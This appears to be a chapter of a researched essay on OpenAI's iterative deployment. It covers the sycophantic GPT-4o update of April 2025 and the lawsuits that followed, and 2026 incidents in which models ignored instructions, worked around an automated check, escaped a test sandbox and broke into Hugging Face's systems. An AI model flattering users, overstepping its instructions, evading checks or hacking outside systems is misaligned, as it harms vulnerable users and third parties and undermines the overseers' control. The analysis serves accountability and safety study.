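In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days. The report drew on eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer model, and some had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called this "reckless" and said the company should be growing more cautious.

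The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and Musk's company xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient.

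Automation could account for much of the lost time, and a small change from one model to the next would need less testing than a large one. But neither explains the omissions the sources complained about. OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could train a model further to help with misuse such as making biological weapons, a check that takes special data and outside experts. The sources said it had done this only with older, less capable models. They also objected that it sometimes tested an intermediate version of a model and then released a later one. OpenAI replied that the two versions were nearly identical and that no rule required the extra training.

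Altman ran OpenAI throughout, so his background alone cannot explain why testing became so much shorter. Competition can explain it, because OpenAI had far more serious rivals in 2025 than when it was testing GPT-4. But OpenAI had also hired many people from fast-moving companies such as Meta, and they may have brought the faster pace with them, so the evidence is not decisive.

Days after the report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. By making an allowance for less cautious rivals in the framework, OpenAI also admits that competition may affect its safety standards.

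Companies under competitive pressure do not always release early, however. In February 2025 Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days after a trial suggested it might help terrorists make biological weapons, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing TIME. A year later it waited about four months before making its Mythos models generally available. Until June 2026 only a few partners working on cyber defence could use them, while Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reported Amodei as saying that this delay had probably used up much of the company's lead of several months. He was defending his record against a critic, but the delay itself is not in doubt. The lead may also have made the delay possible, because a company that is ahead can wait without falling behind.

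Waiting is harder when companies don't know what their rivals are doing. When an interviewer asked Altman in November 2026 whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing" (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He thought the race was harmful and called for more caution. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own either. He wants the whole industry to slow down together.

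### What four firms can show

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SSI are too few to support a general rule, and they are not independent cases. Anthropic's founders and SSI's Sutskever came from OpenAI. Google launched Bard soon after ChatGPT had transformed the market, and Anthropic decided when to release Claude partly based on what others had made public. The companies also influenced each other towards caution. After Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies.

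Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT first is a separate question from why any firm launched a chatbot at all. Suppose three firms each have a working chatbot and a 30% chance of releasing it within a year. The chance that at least one does so is about 66%. If one firm had new leaders who were certain to wait, the chance would still be 51%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the firms decide independently, which real firms do not. But the example shows how leaders could strongly affect what their own firm does while having much less effect on whether the public gets the technology.

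Under other leaders, OpenAI would probably still have sold access to a model by the early 2020s, because it needed the money, but it might well not have launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman went ahead despite his colleagues' doubts, while Amodei had chosen to wait before releasing a capable chatbot of his own. A later launch, perhaps by another company, would probably have set off much the same race.

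Their leaders' backgrounds may also have affected how the two companies justified their releases. OpenAI says it releases models to learn from the people who use them. Amodei argues that Anthropic has to be at the frontier so that its example can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a "race to the top". Both companies now release powerful models often, but Altman's reason is much closer to what YC teaches founders.

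## What did the flattering GPT-4o update show about learning from users?

OpenAI says it releases models partly to learn from the people who use them, which works only if it reads their reactions correctly. In April 2025 it misread their reactions to an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Users liked the update in a small trial, but within days of releasing it to everyone, OpenAI found that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters or agrees with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that a sycophantic model may exploit the quirks of the people who judge its answers instead of giving better answers.

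OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was short and blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with a detailed account of the training, the tests and the decision to launch. Willison (2025), who had found the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a software outage. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI, but much of the second post is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe.

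### What OpenAI changed

After launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in under a year. For each update, OpenAI first trained the model further on good answers written by people or other models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts.

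The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This was a reasonable idea, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had also seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened in general.

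OpenAI said the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one example, which the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them. Nobody was harmed in that exchange, but a user who really had the disorder might well have given the reply a thumbs-up.

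### Why OpenAI launched it

OpenAI ran several kinds of test before the launch. The results of its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions to check areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

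None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

The only warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh a few colleagues' unease against good numbers. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later said that this was the wrong call.

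A founder trained at YC would probably have made the same choice, because Graham's reasoning implies that a company should side with its users when they disagree with its staff. OpenAI also had its own reason to trust users, since the public had proved most of its staff wrong about ChatGPT. OpenAI does not say that this experience affected its 2025 decision, but any company with that history would find it hard to hold back a popular update because a few employees had a bad feeling about it.

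### What a thumbs-up measures

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer shortly after reading it. This is often a fair guide to quality, since someone who asks for code soon finds out whether it runs. But when someone asks whether to quit a job or whether a relative is plotting against them, a pleasing answer can do harm that shows only later. The user can then give that answer the same thumbs-up as a good one.

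An invented example shows how flattery can mislead an A/B test. Suppose 1,000 people each rate one answer. An honest model and a flattering one both please 70% of the 900 people who ask ordinary questions. The other 100 need to hear something unwelcome, and the honest model pleases 40 of them while the flattering model pleases 80. Overall, the flattering model wins 71% to 67%, entirely because of higher ratings from the 100 people it served badly.

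A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong conclusion. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, and it also looked at the same kind of rating, among other measures, in A/B tests. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and the model will then score well on a test that relies on their ratings. The testers' impressions were valuable largely because they did not come from user ratings.

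In its first post, OpenAI said it would change its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first. It would do less for someone who stays satisfied, such as a person whose delusion ChatGPT has been supporting for months.

Users can also shape a model without rating anything. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people publish the outputs they like and a developer trains the next model on them. They call this loop iterative deployment, a narrower meaning than OpenAI's, and prove that it amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each output changes the model in proportion to its reward. If published outputs earn a reward of one and discarded outputs earn zero, this is the same as ordinary training on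 the published ones. So people who choose what to share are in effect setting a reward. Because nobody has written that reward down, it is hard for a developer to understand or control, and it could work against the model's safety training.

Their experiment was much more limited than this conclusion. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small language model, 1,000 tasks in each of three planning puzzles: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers and pushing boxes around a warehouse-like grid. A program checked every plan. The researchers kept only the plans that worked, chose the shortest when a task had several, trained the model on them and repeated the process. After five rounds the model solved about three times as many block and box puzzles as before, and five times as many rover puzzles. Most of the improvement came from selecting which plans to train on. On the block puzzles, the model went from solving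 52 tasks to 154, but it reached only about 79 when the researchers trained it on all its outputs, good and bad.

Corrêa and colleagues showed that selection can change a model substantially. They did not show that users select flattery, because their experiment had no users or ratings, and its judge could reliably distinguish working plans from broken ones. The GPT-4o update is better evidence that users select flattery. Its flattery was also easier to correct, because OpenAI had deliberately added the user ratings and could reduce their weight. A developer would have more trouble finding and removing a bias toward flattery that had entered the training data through millions of people's choices about what to post.

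### The withdrawal and the new rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend it watched users' feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours, so the update was fully withdrawn about five days after its release began.

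OpenAI can fairly count this episode in favour of its method. Its tests had missed a fault, real use exposed it, and the company removed it in less than a week. OpenAI could not have done the same with GPT-2, because anyone could download and keep that model. OpenAI did stop in this case, which fits Mowshowitz's condition that developers use iterative deployment partly to find out when to stop.

OpenAI also says it learned that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. This supports learning from use better than the discovery of the fault does, because no laboratory test could have predicted how people's habits would change. But OpenAI could have noticed this change by studying how people used the existing model, without releasing a worse one.

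The claim that only real use could have exposed the flattery is weaker. OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy because none of them measured it, although the company knew of the risk and its published rules discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process after the rollback, but it could have done so earlier.

In the trial, OpenAI judged users' approval from totals of ratings, preferences and usage. After the launch, users exposed the fault by complaining in public and describing what was wrong. Ratings come only from the person the model has just flattered, but someone who sees another person's conversation can also be alarmed by it and complain. OpenAI has not said which signals persuaded it that weekend, though it thanked everyone who had spoken up.

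It then changed its launch rules in several ways:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, as other safety risks do.
- OpenAI will block a launch on indirect measurements or on testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not done so in April because it expected the change to be minor.

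The second rule departs furthest from startup practice, since it lets a few employees' unease outweigh the approval of users who tried the product. The rule sets no threshold, so OpenAI still has to decide how much unease is enough. The volunteers may also be of limited help with the most serious problems, because people who sign up to test software probably differ from people in a crisis.

### What the lawsuits allege

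The April update lasted less than a week, but GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year. The lawsuits over suicides and delusions mostly concern how OpenAI designed and tested the product in general, rather than the update.

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), filed suit that August in what it calls the first wrongful death case against OpenAI. In the complaint, his parents allege that over months of conversations GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

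Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI's account of the April update does not confirm this. OpenAI admits that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but does not say that they began before the model's launch. The testers' doubts concerned a single update almost a year after the launch.

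In December 2025, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Police said her son killed her and then himself that August. The heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother, Fortune (2025) reported.

In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) granted a request to coordinate 12 of the cases, which OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o. In their request, the plaintiffs blamed a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms,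 heightened sycophancy and constant availability. All four would tend to make a chatbot more pleasant to use, so a company that judged its product by users' approval could have adopted each in good faith.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update suggests that the sycophancy was a mistake. A mistake and a deliberate plan could produce the same model, so the states will need evidence of OpenAI's intent beyond the model's behaviour.

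In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, saying that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, OpenAI would escape strict product liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The families also allege negligence, which does not depend on that distinction in the same way.

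By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, because the state cases would not settle all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In August Ethan Schulman, the judge in charge of the coordinated cases, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Both rulings are procedural, and neither decides whether ChatGPT caused a death. OpenAI has admitted that the GPT-4o update was sycophantic and that such behaviour can raise mental health concerns, but the claims that its models drove particular people to suicide or violence remain allegations.

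### How many people are at risk

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

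The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. Any large population includes many people who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. ChatGPT may help some of them. But the numbers are large enough that a small change in the model's behaviour could matter a lot. If an update led to disaster for one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million, that would be 120 people.

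An A/B test would be very unlikely to detect harm to suicidal users. A trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 who showed signs of suicidal intent in a given week, too few for their reactions to noticeably change the average. Startups can usually ignore this problem because a product that suits 99.85% of its users is a success, and the other users are only disappointed.

### The five conditions applied

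Launching early works for startups when they notice a failure quickly, expose few people to it, and can trace its cause and undo the damage. Their users must also have chosen the product and be able to leave. GPT-4o only partly met these conditions.

OpenAI noticed the April flattery within three days, but slower harms are much harder to see. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork and questions about faith, and his father told The San Francisco Focal that the family had not been worried. Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, a year after the flattering update. His family's suit alleges that ChatGPT had introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted and romanticised death. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the conversations had made Mathias believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. If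 the allegations are true, a harmful exchange looked to others like a teenager's interest in Stoic philosophy, and Mathias would have appeared in usage figures as an engaged user.

The cause was hard to trace even for the update. OpenAI had tested the changes separately but released them together, so it could give only an early assessment of how they had combined. It could still fix the problem by restoring the old model, which did not require knowing what was wrong with the new one. A court considering an individual death does have to establish the cause, which means separating ChatGPT's influence from everything else in the person's life.

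The GPT-4o update differed most from a startup's first product in the number of people exposed. The A/B test limited the update to a small group at first. But after the test produced a misleading result, OpenAI expanded the update to all its users in two days, at a time when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Ralston's advice to start with 10 to 100 customers limits how many people are exposed even when founders misunderstand their feedback. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

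OpenAI could reverse the update almost completely, but it could not undo what people had done on the model's advice. A more balanced answer on Tuesday could not take back someone's decision to quit a job or break with a relative that weekend. If the plaintiffs are right about GPT-4o more generally, the model contributed to deaths, which OpenAI and everyone else can still learn from. The company could recover from such a failure even though some of its users could not.

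People had chosen to use ChatGPT, but they had not chosen the April update, which OpenAI did not announce in advance. They were free to leave, but sycophancy makes people less likely to leave because it pleases them. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT made some users dependent on it. Suzanne Adams had even less choice, if her heirs are right, because the conversations they say endangered her were her son's.

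## What did OpenAI conclude from its models' failures in 2026?

OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o update to the public, but two episodes in 2026 affected people outside the company without any launch. In one, a model that only staff could use posted its work on a public website against instructions. In the other, models taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI treated the first episode as support for iterative deployment. Altman has tried to interpret the second the same way, but that is much harder to do.

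### The model that kept trying

In spring 2026, a limited group of OpenAI staff were using a model built to work by itself for very long periods. It had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had tested the model beforehand and was monitoring its use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, reports that the model still misbehaved in ways the tests had not covered. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way to finish the task.

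In one case, OpenAI gave the model a task from a public contest in training small language models efficiently, and told it to report its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions asked entrants to post their results publicly on GitHub, and the model did that too. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by an Anthropic model that an outside firm was testing. Nobody seems to have been worse off, and the contest gained a good idea. But OpenAI could not take the idea back, and closing the entry would not have helped any more if the model had posted something dangerous.

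In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private answers to a problem and deliberately worked around an automated check to do so. OpenAI suspended access. It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI gave no figures, graded the results itself, and could not reproduce the original situations exactly. But OpenAI restored access only to a limited group, and it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before the July post.

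OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It argued that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do, so developers also have to watch a model in limited use and be able to stop it. The experience is better evidence for learning from use than the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's staff knew about sycophancy before that launch but had not tested for it.

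However, "deployment" here meant use by OpenAI's own employees. A small, supervised group found the faults, which supports trying a model on a few people before many. It also suggests that a developer can learn a good deal without a public release, so it doesn't support the weakest step in OpenAI's argument, that needing to watch people use a system means having to release it to the public.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

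On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI system acting on its own had broken into part of the company's production systems over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know whose AI system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in.

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack. It reduced the safeguards to see the most they could do, and ran the test in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, got out and looked for the test's answers on other companies' computers. The research model did most of the damage.

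*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the full account OpenAI published in August, reports that most of the agents, meaning copies of a model working on their own, already had answers that would have earned full marks. They had misjudged how OpenAI would grade them, and the break-in did not improve their scores. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Almost all the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the intrusion were among these 198, and OpenAI thinks the lack of any safe way to give up helped push the agents towards riskier methods.

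| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents communicating and reaching the internet when they should not |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff open an investigation, make repairs and later restart the tests |
| 9–12 July | Agents break into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, then into Hugging Face |
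| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also accessed credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets, which could have spread the harm to other developers who rely on them. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and reported the break-in to the police.

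OpenAI found that its models, in addition to attacking Hugging Face and the Modal customer, had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Axios reported that the models also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI disclosed what had happened fairly quickly once it knew, but the disclosure was incomplete, and Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more detail. Brockman avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, saying that the company was still investigating. The August report was much more thorough, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation the same day. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according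 to The Record. Alabama's attorney general nonetheless subpoenaed OpenAI.

### Exposure before launch

The launch-early rule limits harm by keeping the first release small, so it does not limit harm that occurs before any release. The people exposed to the fault at Hugging Face were not users. They had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's test and did not know it was running.

No decision about launching would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was already withholding the research model. Withholding a model is OpenAI's oldest precaution, which it took with GPT-2. The company at first called the research model "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was an internal prototype it had never meant to release.

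The models were also more dangerous in the test than they would have been in a product. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Developers have a good reason to remove safeguards in such a test, since they need to know what a model could do for someone who had got around them. But OpenAI had built its strongest protections for releases, which were less risky than the test.

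In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic found four incidents. Anthropic's founders came mainly from research, so it would be a mistake to blame the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's startup habits alone. All three companies had models whose hacking skills were improving quickly, and all three needed to test those skills.

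### What OpenAI could have learned earlier

Altman discussed the break-ins on 18 November at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, he described them as lessons learned along the way. He said OpenAI followed iterative deployment and that the only way it knew to make the technology safe was to face reality.

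This view has some merit. OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain its models and thought it was sound. The models escaped through previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software, which OpenAI could hardly have listed in advance. It also learned how readily agents would cooperate outside their assigned tasks, and that some would refuse to join in.

But OpenAI had enough evidence from inside the company to act before its models reached Hugging Face. Its staff saw agents evading their restrictions in late May, more than six weeks earlier. The alert in June and the outage in July gave it two more chances to act. The people who handled the outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen, so the main failure was in how the company shared and used what it already knew. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not switched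 them on for this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

The break-in mainly added urgency. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman called it OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. Organisations often ignore small warnings until something serious happens, so an accident that changes their behaviour has some value. That value is a poor argument for relying on accidents as a method, though, because a company that acts only after an outsider has been hurt needs its first serious accident to be a mild one.

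OpenAI's review in August was less reassuring than Altman's remarks in November. The company wrote that the Hugging Face intrusion "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". It said the intrusion reinforced the need to keep safeguards ahead of what models can do, if necessary by slowing the models' progress. In a July post, OpenAI had said that the long-running model reinforced the value of iterative deployment. By coincidence, it published that post on the same day that its investigators connected the intrusion to its own models.

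Ben Thompson put the criticism to Brockman in the September interview with Stratechery. OpenAI had talked publicly since February about models that would be good at hacking, and Thompson asked why it had not used one to check whether its own test environment was secure. He said he was most struck by how little concern OpenAI seemed to have had for cybersecurity in the incident.

Brockman replied that the test did have a protected environment, and that the models had been very creative in escaping it. He also argued that earlier models would have found far fewer weaknesses, so looking for them sooner would have achieved much less. He conceded that OpenAI could perhaps have started a couple of months earlier. He added that early in the year some of the company's best engineers had built the most secure environment they could, but he did not say whether the July test had used it.

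Thompson saw a risk that a company could always put a job off because the next model would do it better. Brockman agreed that AI usually takes a bit longer than expected to become good enough, and that developers should build some protections in the ordinary way in the meantime. His defence of the timing still resembles Altman's advice in the *Startup Playbook* to think only about problems that will arise at ten times a company's current size. The advice is sensible when a company can fix a problem soon after it appears. There is no evidence that Brockman had it in mind, and any busy engineering team might reason the same way.

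Brockman also drew a lesson in favour of wide access. He said the instinctive response to models that can hack is to restrict them severely, and that this had taken away time defenders could have used to protect themselves. Hugging Face's experience partly supports him. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, and finished in hours what would normally take days. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access. This experience is a good reason to get models to defenders, though it doesn't justify testing them carelessly.

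### What changed

OpenAI made its largest changes to the stage before release. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. If staff receive the most serious kind of alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that goes beyond its Preparedness Framework.

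In early August OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because of the model's hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the slowdown and argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the length of a delay matters less than whether developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Brockman called it the company's most aligned model yet, but outsiders could not easily judge whether four weeks had been enough. Several people who had led OpenAI's safety work, including Johannes Heidecke and Joshua Achiam, had recently left.

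OpenAI also accepted more outside checks. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it supported a California law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report any loss of control over a model, and that it asked the state to also cover the monitoring of models during development. Two years earlier, it had opposed SB 1047. In November it announced that independent researchers from METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI systems, would assess its models' safety.

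Brockman described all this to Thompson as "a cultural change in a lot of ways". He meant a change in how teams work together and how strict their standards are, but he insisted that OpenAI had always cared about safety. According to ifeng.com (凤凰网), he said at DealBook that the whole industry was going through a huge cultural shift because models had become so capable. A culture is hard to observe from outside, and executives have an incentive to announce a new one after an embarrassment. The monitoring rules and the postponed training are better evidence of change, because they took money and time.

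Altman's public statements became much more cautious over eight days in September. On the 3rd, he told Axios that the development of AI "has all gone quite well so far", though the challenge was getting harder (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). On the 11th, he told Fortune that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would pause or stop AI development even against his investors' wishes (Shontell, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, 2026). He also called a stock market listing ill-timed and said that OpenAI's would not happen before 2027.

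On 13 September, Sam Altman backed "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced models so that people's ability to control them can keep up. He said it would have a downside but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Altman had known about the Hugging Face break-in for more than six weeks when he told Axios that things had gone well, so the break-in does not fully explain this shift. In the days between that remark and the shift, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Altman may have been responding to public alarm, or may have felt freer to slow down once a rival had offered to do the same. OpenAI's actions are better evidence of what it concluded than his tone is, and it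 had begun to slow its training in the weeks after the break-in.

OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Mowshowitz wants developers to learn from deployment when to stop, but here OpenAI learned it from work inside the company rather than from customers' use of a released product.

### Risks worth accepting

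In early October, Altman told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he was explaining how his view of regulation differed from Amodei's. Altman would not severely restrict access to AI even to guarantee no major hacks or scams, because he expected people to do far more good than bad with it. He told his audience to accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", but not catastrophic ones.

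This is a reasonable position on misuse by customers. Society accepts some crashes and fraud because it would lose a great deal by banning cars, banks and the internet. But the argument fits the break-in at Hugging Face badly. No customer was exercising any freedom, and Hugging Face got nothing in return for the risk. OpenAI's models acted without anyone directing them, during a test that the company could have run more safely or postponed.

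OpenAI did not understand the risk of the break-in, either. The damage was limited, partly because Hugging Face detected the intruders and stopped them, but OpenAI learned the limits only afterwards. Its staff would have made the same decisions beforehand even if the agents had gone on to alter the public models on Hugging Face's site and thousands of developers had downloaded them. Following Altman's rule therefore requires a way to tell in advance which risks are bounded, and OpenAI did not have one in July.

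OpenAI has kept the central idea of iterative deployment, that developers learn from systems in use, but it has changed when safeguards start and what it must know before it goes ahead. In its 2025 statement of the doctrine, OpenAI expected to release a system with safeguards and learn from the results. By September 2026, Altman was telling Fortune that OpenAI should not even train a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it. Miles Brundage had feared the opposite burden of proof, under which people who want to hold a model back must first show that it is dangerous.

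The new condition is in some tension with Altman's remarks at DealBook. If contact with reality is the only known way to make AI safe, a developer cannot have a convincing safety case before that contact. The two are compatible only if the first contact is small enough that a failure stays inside the company. OpenAI appears to be attempting this with its largest planned training run, which was still on hold in late August while the company studied smaller runs.

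## When does learning from mistakes fail as a method?

Studying small training runs before a large one makes sense only if people can survive their mistakes with the small system and if what they learn still holds for the large one. Startups usually meet both conditions, because a failed web page harms few people and the next page is much like the last. Risk scholars were writing about technologies that don't meet these conditions long before OpenAI existed.

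### The case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that taking risks makes life safer. He compared anticipation, in which a central authority regulates slowly and tries to prevent errors, with resilience, in which many people try things quickly, make mistakes and recover. He thought resilience was usually better.

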